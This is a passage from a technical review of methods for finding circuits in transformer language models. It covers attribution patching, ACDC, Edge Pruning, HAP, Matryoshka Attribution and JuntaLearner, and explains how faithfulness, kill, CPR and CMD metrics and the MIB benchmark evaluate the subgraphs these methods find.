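A single node can also interact with the rest of the model, and the difference between its noising and denoising scores shows the sign of this interaction. Noising gives the higher score in an AND gate and denoising gives the higher score in an OR gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found the OR pattern in name mover 9.9 and the AND pattern in S-inhibition head 8.6, which matches the roles Wang and colleagues had given those heads.

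They also showed that the gap cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the node, how far it moves everything that bypasses the node, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. Noising and denoising should therefore rank nodes almost identically when the two prompts differ very little. On subject–verb agreement, where the corruption switches one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the two names traded places but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A closely matched pair of prompts makes the ranking more reliable, but it also limits which nodes the experiment can find.

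### Backup heads and self-repair

The name movers and backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave much like an OR gate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, which changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would predict. The OR gate is only partial, because in a perfect one the individual effects would be zero. Here each head contributes something, and the remaining heads compensate for those removed.

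Researchers call this self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues saw it at the level of whole layers in Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Researchers disagree about what causes self-repair. The normalisation step may contribute, because it rescales whatever remains in the residual stream after a head's output is removed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda attribute self-repair partly to this rescaling and partly to a small number of neurons that counteract erasure. The paper itself argues that heads already oppose each other in the clean model. It tested seven heads on IOI and describes all of them as counterweights. On that view, some apparent repair happens because a head that was pushing against the answer pushes less hard once the heads it opposes are gone. Gong and colleagues found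 that freezing the normalisation made the backup heads easier to identify, so rescaling is unlikely to account for those heads.

Better estimates of individual effects would not solve the problem. A head might do nothing while the name movers work but take over their function when they fail. On the clean prompt, its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on these three quantities can distinguish the two heads.

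They therefore measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $S$ of primary heads:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, while a backup gets a high score. With the three name movers as $S$, a documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time (a ROC AUC of 0.941). The best score taken from the intact model alone, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.665, and EAP-IG reached 0.581.

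The backups seem to be specific to the name movers, rather than heads that any serious damage to the model would bring out. To check this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused when removed. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

The method needs two forward passes per candidate head for each batch of prompts, which is an acceptable amount of compute. But the researcher has to know the primary heads already, so the method can only complete a circuit that someone has partly found.

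### Thresholds and greedy pruning

The simplest selection rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, or every edge above a threshold. It needs no computation beyond the scoring. But the scores measure each edge's effect with every other edge intact, so the rule misses both inputs of an OR gate.

ACDC, the automated search of Conmy and colleagues, takes earlier removals into account. It works back from the logits one edge at a time, replacing each edge's activation with the corrupted one. If the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

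Suppose ACDC tests the edge from A first in the OR gate. Removing it doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it. Removing the edge from B then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the edge from B first, it would have kept the edge from A instead. Either subgraph reproduces the behaviour but contains only one of the two heads. ACDC can also discard many edges whose individual effects are slightly below $\tau$, even if their combined effect is large.

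*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared ACDC with a greedy selection from EAP-IG scores on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small. Each method had to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means the subgraph gives the same output distribution as the full model and 0 means it does no better than one with no edges. Some of the results are below.

| Behaviour | Edges kept by ACDC | Forward passes for ACDC | Edges kept from EAP-IG scores |
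|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 |

On the first two behaviours, the scores are nearly as good as the search and take far less compute, because selecting edges from them requires no forward passes. On the other three, they need five to thirteen times as many edges as the search. ACDC also fails when the model completes a sentence with a country's capital, where none of the three thresholds Khadka tried gave a faithfulness above 0.72.

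Khadka's own method trains an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from the 3,000 with the highest EAP-IG scores. It produced larger subgraphs than ACDC on nine of the ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a subgraph of the same size chosen by score alone, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. Choosing edges by score alone therefore leaves out some that the behaviour depends on, although this experiment doesn't show whether the cause is interactions between edges or errors in the gradient estimates.

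### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC needs thousands of forward passes on GPT-2 small, and CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace the search with training. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask. It works like the switch $i_{uv}$ in Hanna and colleagues' formula, but it can also take values between 0 and 1, which mix the normal and corrupted activations. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to minimise

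$$\text{KL}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{subgraph}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current share of edges removed and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The training process adds noise to each mask, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips it, so that many masks settle at exactly 0 or 1. A final threshold turns the rest into yes or no.

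Each mask's gradient depends on the current values of all the others, so Edge Pruning can respond to interactions that a one-time score would miss. In the OR gate example, with masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - m_A - m_B)$. When both masks are 1, the slope is zero, as it was for attribution patching. But the sparsity penalty lowers the masks, and once their sum falls below 1, the output drops and the gradient raises the masks again. Training can preserve the output and reduce the penalty by keeping one edge fully open and closing the other. Chen and colleagues found that Edge Pruning, like ACDC, recovers only one edge in the toy OR gate. The initial mask values determine which one.

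Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. Bhaskar and colleagues also used it to find subgraphs of CodeLlama-13B that contain about 0.04% of the edges and match the full model on Boolean expressions.

Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the circuits of two transformers that Tracr, a compiler, had built from known programs. This result deserves less weight because Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found essentially no interaction between a node and the paths around it in 99 of 129 such compiled programs. A method can therefore do well on many of these models without handling interactions.

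The main drawback is memory use. Each receiver now gets its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store all those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. Training also takes much longer than scoring. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, timed both on IOI in GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU. Scoring with EAP took 4 seconds, and training with Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds.

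Gu and colleagues combine EAP and Edge Pruning in a method called HAP. They first use EAP with a lenient threshold to discard edges that look unimportant, then run Edge Pruning on the rest, using the EAP scores to initialize the masks. The results below are with about 94% of edges removed, and accuracy means agreement with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

| Method | Time in seconds | Accuracy | Logit difference |
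|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 0.698 | 3.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 | 0.772 | 3.48 |
| HAP | 1,579 | 0.759 | 3.42 |

HAP keeps all four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), while EAP alone loses some of them when the subgraph must be small. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the heads working cooperatively, which they say gives each a low individual score. That explanation seems incomplete, because exact noising gives every cooperating head in an AND gate a high score, and Wang and colleagues found these four heads by noising. The gradient may be a better explanation, because the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, where a saturated softmax can make the gradient nearly zero.

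HAP can keep a head only if the head's edges pass the first filter. A backup head with a score close to zero may never reach the pruning stage. Gu and colleagues tested HAP on one task in one small model and did not tune the filter's threshold.

### Running the experiment in both directions

Keeping only one edge of an OR gate can be correct, depending on what the subgraph is for. If the subgraph only has to reproduce the behaviour, one edge is enough. If removing the subgraph has to destroy the behaviour, the subgraph needs both edges. For an AND gate, reproducing the behaviour takes both edges, but destroying it takes only one. An ADDER gate needs both edges in either case. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single smallest subgraph serves both purposes.

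They propose running any selection method twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Comparing the two subgraphs then sorts the edges:

- edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates;
- edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates;
- edges that both find belong to ADDER gates.

To check these labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small on IOI and measured the change in the output distribution, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. At supposed AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. At supposed OR gates, removing one edge changed it little, and at supposed ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. The labels also fit the known circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several backups, whereas AND gates usually joined heads with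 different functions.

The combined procedure takes roughly twice as much computation. Removing the combined subgraph damaged the model more than removing a subgraph with the same number of edges found by noising alone. This was true for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on all three tasks that Chen and colleagues tried. Subgraphs from different random seeds also agreed better, as expected if the choice between interchangeable edges had been causing some of the variation. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the average number of differences between two Edge Pruning subgraphs fell by about 90.

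The sorting works only if the two runs find subgraphs of similar size. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising subgraph and be mislabeled as AND. The share of edges in each kind of gate varied greatly between methods, so we can't use these shares to estimate how common each gate is in GPT-2. The scheme also has no label for other arrangements, such as an exclusive-or gate, which is active when exactly one of its inputs is.

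### One ordering for every size

Edge Pruning aims at one level of sparsity per run. A researcher who wants subgraphs of ten sizes needs about ten runs, and a small one need not sit inside a larger one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn a single ordering of the nodes, so that every smaller subgraph nests inside every larger one like a Russian doll. They start each node $v$ with a score $s_v = 0$ and repeat these steps:

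1. Draw a budget $k$ at random, between 1 and one less than the number of nodes, along with a clean and a corrupted prompt.
2. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the masks $\alpha_v = \sigma(s_v + c_k)$ sum to exactly $k$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace each node's output with $\alpha_v z_v + (1 - \alpha_v) z'_v$, where $z_v$ and $z'_v$ are again its outputs in the current run and on the corrupted prompt.
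4. Measure how well the model still gives the clean answer, and update all the scores by gradient descent.

If three nodes have scores of 2, 0 and −2, then for $k = 1$ the constant is about −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For $k = 2$, the constant is about 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing $k$ raises every mask but never changes their order. Because $k$ varies from step to step, training tests the same ordering at every size. After training, the $k$ nodes with the highest scores form the subgraph of size $k$.

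The first training step is closely related to the gradient methods. All scores start at zero, so every mask equals $k$ divided by the number of nodes, and every node is set partway between its values on the clean and corrupted prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent, averaged over budgets, gives a version of integrated gradients. In later steps the masks are no longer equal, so each node's gradient is computed in a model where the likely members of the subgraph are mostly intact and the other nodes are mostly corrupted.

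The method needs no sparsity penalty. The two older mask methods that Arora and colleagues tested took about 50 times as much computation, because they had to learn a separate mask for each circuit size. For whole heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues had to tune only the new method's learning rate, but finer units required another adjustment to the optimiser. When they published, the method ranked first on the leaderboard of a public benchmark for finding circuits.

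Mask training can still go wrong in two ways. First, masks can be partly open during training, but in the final subgraph each is either open or closed. In the toy OR gate, any two mask values that sum to 1 produce the full output, so the loss doesn't favor either head. Second, training optimizes for keeping the clean answer while the remaining nodes are corrupted. Once the top-ranked heads are enough for that, a backup head helps little more than an irrelevant one, and it may rank far down the list.

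### Holding the backups still

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of the same difficulty. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Removing her throw therefore doesn't save the bottle, even though her throw broke it. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, in which case the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

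Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this to language models. They corrupt a set of nodes $M$ and pin some later nodes $W$, the witnesses, to their clean activations:

$$\text{effect}(M; W) = LD(x) - LD\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x'),\ W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

A backup that is among the witnesses keeps its clean-run behavior, so it cannot compensate. Since nobody knows in advance which nodes to pin, the method averages over random witness sets.

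On IOI, using witnesses reverses the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Without witnesses, corrupting the backups had an effect of 0.74 and corrupting the primaries had an effect of 0.14. With witnesses, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries. The 0.74 probably refers to all eight backups together, which would reconcile it with other work finding that individual backups have small effects. A group with an effect that large is active in the intact model, which gives some support to the idea that the opposition between these heads was already present before any intervention.

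Witnesses help only when the backup changes its behaviour after the main component is corrupted. In the toy OR gate, both heads output 1 from the start. Pinning B to its clean value keeps the gate's output at 1 when A is corrupted, so A still gets no credit. For this kind of redundancy, the corrupted set has to include both heads.

JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, can use both ideas. It gives each head a trainable number that controls how likely the head is to be in a set. At each step, it draws several sets, corrupts each one on the same prompt pairs, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets whose corruption does more damage. It runs the model with each head corrupted, pinned or free, never a mixture of these, and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradients.

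The sets shrink over the run, with default sizes of 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2 small. Large sets are useful early on because they are more likely to contain both heads of a redundant pair. Before any training, a random set of 20 heads contains a given pair about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for a set of three. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that cause the damage from those that happened to be drawn with them. The final ranking uses the sum of each head's gradients over the whole run, with a cap so that one lucky draw cannot dominate.

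Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average scores on three measures. Faithfulness is the behaviour that remains after corrupting the heads outside the subgraph, kill is the behaviour lost after corrupting the subgraph, and net is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three give extra weight to small subgraphs.

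| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution nearly matches JuntaLearner on faithfulness but does worse on kill. This fits their training goals, since Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the subgraph, while JuntaLearner corrupts the subgraph itself.

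With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is ahead of exact patching by at most 0.01 on each average, even though exact patching ignores interactions between heads. The larger lead in the top row comes from picking the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task and measure, an advantage exact patching did not have. On these tasks, most of JuntaLearner's improvement over EAP and EAP-IG seems to come from measuring effects instead of estimating them.

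The evidence for each ingredient is also weaker than the IOI example suggests. The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses. A statistical model fitted to the training runs predicted that pinning every eligible witness would lower all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it predicted a better net score but worse kill and faithfulness. One plausible reason is that an early head often acts through later ones, so pinning those later heads blocks the early head's normal route as well as the repair. Shrinking the set size was predicted to do better than training on single heads on all three measures for all three models. But each predicted difference was smaller than one standard deviation, so the case rests on the agreement among all nine.

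JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not on the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of all 1,024 heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching, which finishes in seconds or minutes. The main experiments left out the MLP layers, so they can't show whether an MLP layer takes over when a head fails.

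## Testing whether a subgraph is the right one

Researchers test a subgraph for several properties because it can have some without the others. For example, a subgraph may reproduce a behaviour, but removing it from the model may not destroy that behaviour.

### Five properties

Let $m(S)$ be the mean logit difference on clean prompts when the nodes in $S$ run normally and every other node has its corrupted activation. If $N$ is the full set of nodes and $C$ is the subgraph, then

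$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance on the task remains when everything outside the subgraph is corrupted. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measure necessity with "kill", which is how much performance is lost when the subgraph itself is corrupted, so it equals one minus the faithfulness of the rest of the model.

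Wang and colleagues also wanted their IOI circuit to be complete and minimal. A complete subgraph responds to damage as the full model does. This means that for every set $K$ of nodes in the subgraph, the difference

$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \,\big|$$

is small. If $K$ is empty, this compares the intact subgraph with the intact model, so a complete subgraph must also be faithful. A minimal subgraph has no idle nodes. For each node $v$, there is some set $K$ of other nodes in the subgraph for which

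$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \,\big|$$

is large. The definition needs $K$ because of redundant pairs like the OR gate.

The toy gates show how these properties come apart. The last row adds a third head that has no effect on the output.

| Subgraph | Faithfulness | Kill | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, in the OR gate | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A alone, in the AND gate | 0 | 1 | No | No |
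| A alone, in the ADDER gate | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| A, B and an idle head, in the OR gate | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

The fifth property is task specificity. A subgraph may have a high kill score only because every task needs it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

$$\text{net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{kill}_j(C)\}$$

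In GPT-2 small, corrupting the first MLP layer alone destroys performance on every task tested, so that layer has a kill score near 1 and a net score near 0. The cap at 1 matters for subgraphs like the IOI circuit. Removing that circuit does more damage than corrupting every head, which gives it a kill score of about 1.3.

A high net score requires a high kill score, but the reverse isn't true. On Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that EAP-IG matched the best methods' kill scores on four of five tasks but had a negative net score on three. It tended to pick the same heads for different tasks.

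### The same circuit under different experiments

The measured faithfulness of a given subgraph depends on how researchers corrupt the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they patched nodes, edges or longer paths, what values they substituted, which token positions they patched, and whether they patched the circuit itself or everything outside it.

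Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% using mean activations and patching whole nodes at specific token positions. Patching edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing the means with activations from corrupted prompts lowered the scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Patching at every token position also lowered them. The circuit is defined by particular edges at particular positions, so patching those should be the closest test of it, and doing so gave a median faithfulness well above 100%.

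The score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

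The scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit does much worse or much better than the model on many prompts.

The choice of replacement had an even larger effect on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues used activations from prompts about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never gave the right answer, although guessing would be right a third of the time. It did far better with mean activations. The activations from the other prompts contain evidence for a particular wrong sport, so the circuit has to overcome that evidence as well as recall the right sport.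 The original work set out to find where the model recalls the fact, not the whole circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement is part of the task's definition, so a circuit can be the best one only for a given set of prompts and procedure. They recommend patching edges to test claims about edges, and describing the procedure precisely.

### One score for many sizes

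Faithfulness also depends on the size of the subgraph. The full model always scores 1, so a poor ranking of edges will look good if the researcher keeps enough of them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the resulting curve with two numbers. They count a node as all of its outgoing edges, so that subgraphs of nodes and of edges are on the same scale. If $C_k$ is the subgraph that contains a share $k$ of the edges, then

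$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. A ranking whose subgraphs matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

Mueller and colleagues use two numbers because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do a task, while others wanted to find every part that affects its performance, including those that hurt it. For example, a subgraph that leaves out the IOI circuit's negative name movers can have a larger logit difference than the full model, and so a faithfulness above 1. This raises CPR, but it also raises CMD, for which lower is better.

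Because CPR has no upper limit, overshooting at one size can make up for falling short at another. Here are two invented rankings:

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness of ranking P | Faithfulness of ranking Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 to 40% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 40 to 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 1 | 1 |
| **CMD** | 0 | 0.2 |

For Q, CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, the same as for P. CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, because both errors add to it. If Q's faithfulness in the middle range were 3, its CPR would rise to 1.3, higher than that of a ranking that matches the model exactly.

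*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly find harmful components. These components have large effects, so they enter the subgraph early and lower its faithfulness. The objection seems strongest for small subgraphs, which may contain a harmful head but not yet the helpful heads that outweigh it. In a larger subgraph that contains both, the harmful head brings the output closer to the full model's.

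A further problem affects both measures. They weight sizes on a linear scale, so half the weight falls on subgraphs with 50 to 100% of the edges, and less than 1% falls on those with under 1% of the edges. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, simply because faithfulness has to rise to 1 by the time every edge is back. They propose a measure called compactness:

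$$\text{compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\, \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

Here $A(k)$ is the share of prompt pairs for which the subgraph of size $k$ gives the clean answer a higher logit than the corrupted one. On this logarithmic scale, sizes from 0.1% to 1% get a third of the weight. Compactness can't exceed 1, so overshooting doesn't help. But compactness misses any effect too small to change which answer has the higher logit.

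The circuit recognition score (CRS) of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also uses a logarithmic scale but keeps these partial effects:

$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $h(\ell_j)$ is the faithfulness, kill or net score at size $\ell_j$, and $w_j$ is the spacing between sizes on the logarithmic scale. Its cap means that it can't distinguish a subgraph that matches the model from one that overshoots.

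The choice between these summaries can change which ranking scores best. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared two rankings of components for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered the behaviour from the smallest subgraph sizes onward. The second had a faithfulness of zero until the subgraph contained about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better), but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 to 0.59). CRS is more useful here for someone looking for a small subgraph.

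### The MIB benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes many of the choices that Miller and colleagues found to matter. In its circuit localization track, each clean prompt has predefined corrupted prompts, and every evaluation uses activations from a corrupted prompt. A separate track tests methods for finding variables inside activations.

The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. The track excludes tasks that a model does badly, which leaves twelve model-task pairs. GPT-2 small is included only for IOI, and it answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, for example.

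Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a secret one. For IOI, the secret set has names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. A team submits either a score for every node or edge, or nine subgraphs of increasing size. The test sets range from 1,000 prompts for IOI to 50 for the colour questions, so small score differences on the colour questions mean little.

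In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table first lists results for methods that Mueller and colleagues had already tested, then some of the results from the shared task. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | Qwen, IOI: CPR | Qwen, IOI: CMD | Qwen, colours: CPR | Qwen, colours: CMD |
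|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Shared task: combination of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
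| Shared task: edges with stable signs | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. Exact patching did well for GPT-2 but much worse for Qwen. This could be because exact patching is slow, so they had to use fewer prompts, or because it scores each edge separately. Subgraphs of nodes did poorly because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges.

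The two measures can rank the same method differently. On IOI, the logit difference of the subgraphs found by UGS, the learned-mask method, stayed close to the model's, with a CMD of 0.03 in both models. But their CPR was just under 1, well below that of EAP-IG. UGS trains its mask to keep the model's output distribution unchanged, so its training doesn't reward a logit difference larger than the model's.

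The combination of methods had the highest CPR on all three model-task pairs that its team entered. The method in the last row drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the training data. Its CMD was among the best on most pairs, but on colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues say all the results come from the secret test set, but their figures for the older methods are identical to those Mueller and colleagues gave for the public set. The small leads over EAP-IG may therefore be partly due to the different test set.

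In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every model-task pair, by 46% to 343%.

A ranking whose subgraphs matched the model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the subgraphs strongly exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer. This is expected, because Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that overshooting accounted for most of the method's CPR lead on the public test set. There, using subgraphs of nodes, the method's CMD averaged about 0.92 over the twelve pairs, compared with 0.24 for their own JuntaLearner. Random edge rankings did better in Mueller and colleagues' tests, with CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

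Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they proposed both the rival method, JuntaLearner, and some of the measures. But CMD comes from the benchmark, and they report that Matryoshka Attribution did better than JuntaLearner on their own measure, CRS, because its faithfulness rises earlier. The leaderboard result is good evidence that Matryoshka Attribution finds components that favour the right answer, but much weaker evidence that its subgraphs behave like the model.

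A shared procedure makes scores comparable, but they still depend on the procedure. For GPT-2 on IOI, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted prompts to find the subgraph and 0.29 when it used means. Mueller and colleagues expected this kind of gap because the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to evaluate the subgraph. Faithfulness formulas also differ in the order of averaging. As written, the formula of Arora and colleagues averages the ratio over prompts, while that of Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues takes the ratio of two averages.

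### Models whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so none of these measures compares a subgraph with it. Completeness is particularly hard to test without the true circuit, because the definition covers every subset $K$ of the subgraph, and the IOI circuit has far too many subsets to check. As a substitute, some researchers measure the faithfulness of everything outside the subgraph, which is one minus the kill score. Mueller and colleagues object that removing only part of a circuit can easily lower a model's performance, as the AND gate shows.

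One alternative is to test methods on a model that someone built to follow a known algorithm. Even then, the right answer can depend on the experiment. Miller and colleagues re-examined the two compiled transformers where Conmy and colleagues' search had done poorly with corrupted activations. One reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The edge from the input to the second-layer head contributes only the position of each token. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so corrupting the edge has no effect, but replacing it with zeros removes that information. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct only if the experiment replaces edges with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the circuits that are correct for corrupted prompts and made every method work on edges,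 all three methods they tested recovered both circuits perfectly.

Mueller and colleagues trained a more realistic test model, with six layers of four heads each, to do IOI using a simplified version of the known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked an edge from that circuit above one outside it.

| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying the activations of each layer | 0.81 |
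| EAP, using means | 0.78 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 |
| EAP, using corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |

A random ranking should average 0.5, so the 0.44 gives some idea of the noise, and differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. But the methods clearly rank in a different order than they do on real models. Information flow routes, which compares the vectors at the two ends of an edge without any intervention, ties with the version of EAP-IG that did best on the real models. On IOI in Qwen, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.69, barely better than a random ranking's. Exact patching, which had one of the best scores for GPT-2, usually ranked the true edges below the others.

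This may reflect the test model more than the methods, since the model is small and does only one task. It could also mean that finding a faithful subgraph is a different problem from finding the edges a model uses. If several subgraphs can reproduce the same behaviour, a method could score well on faithfulness and still return the wrong edges.

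## Whether a task has one subgraph

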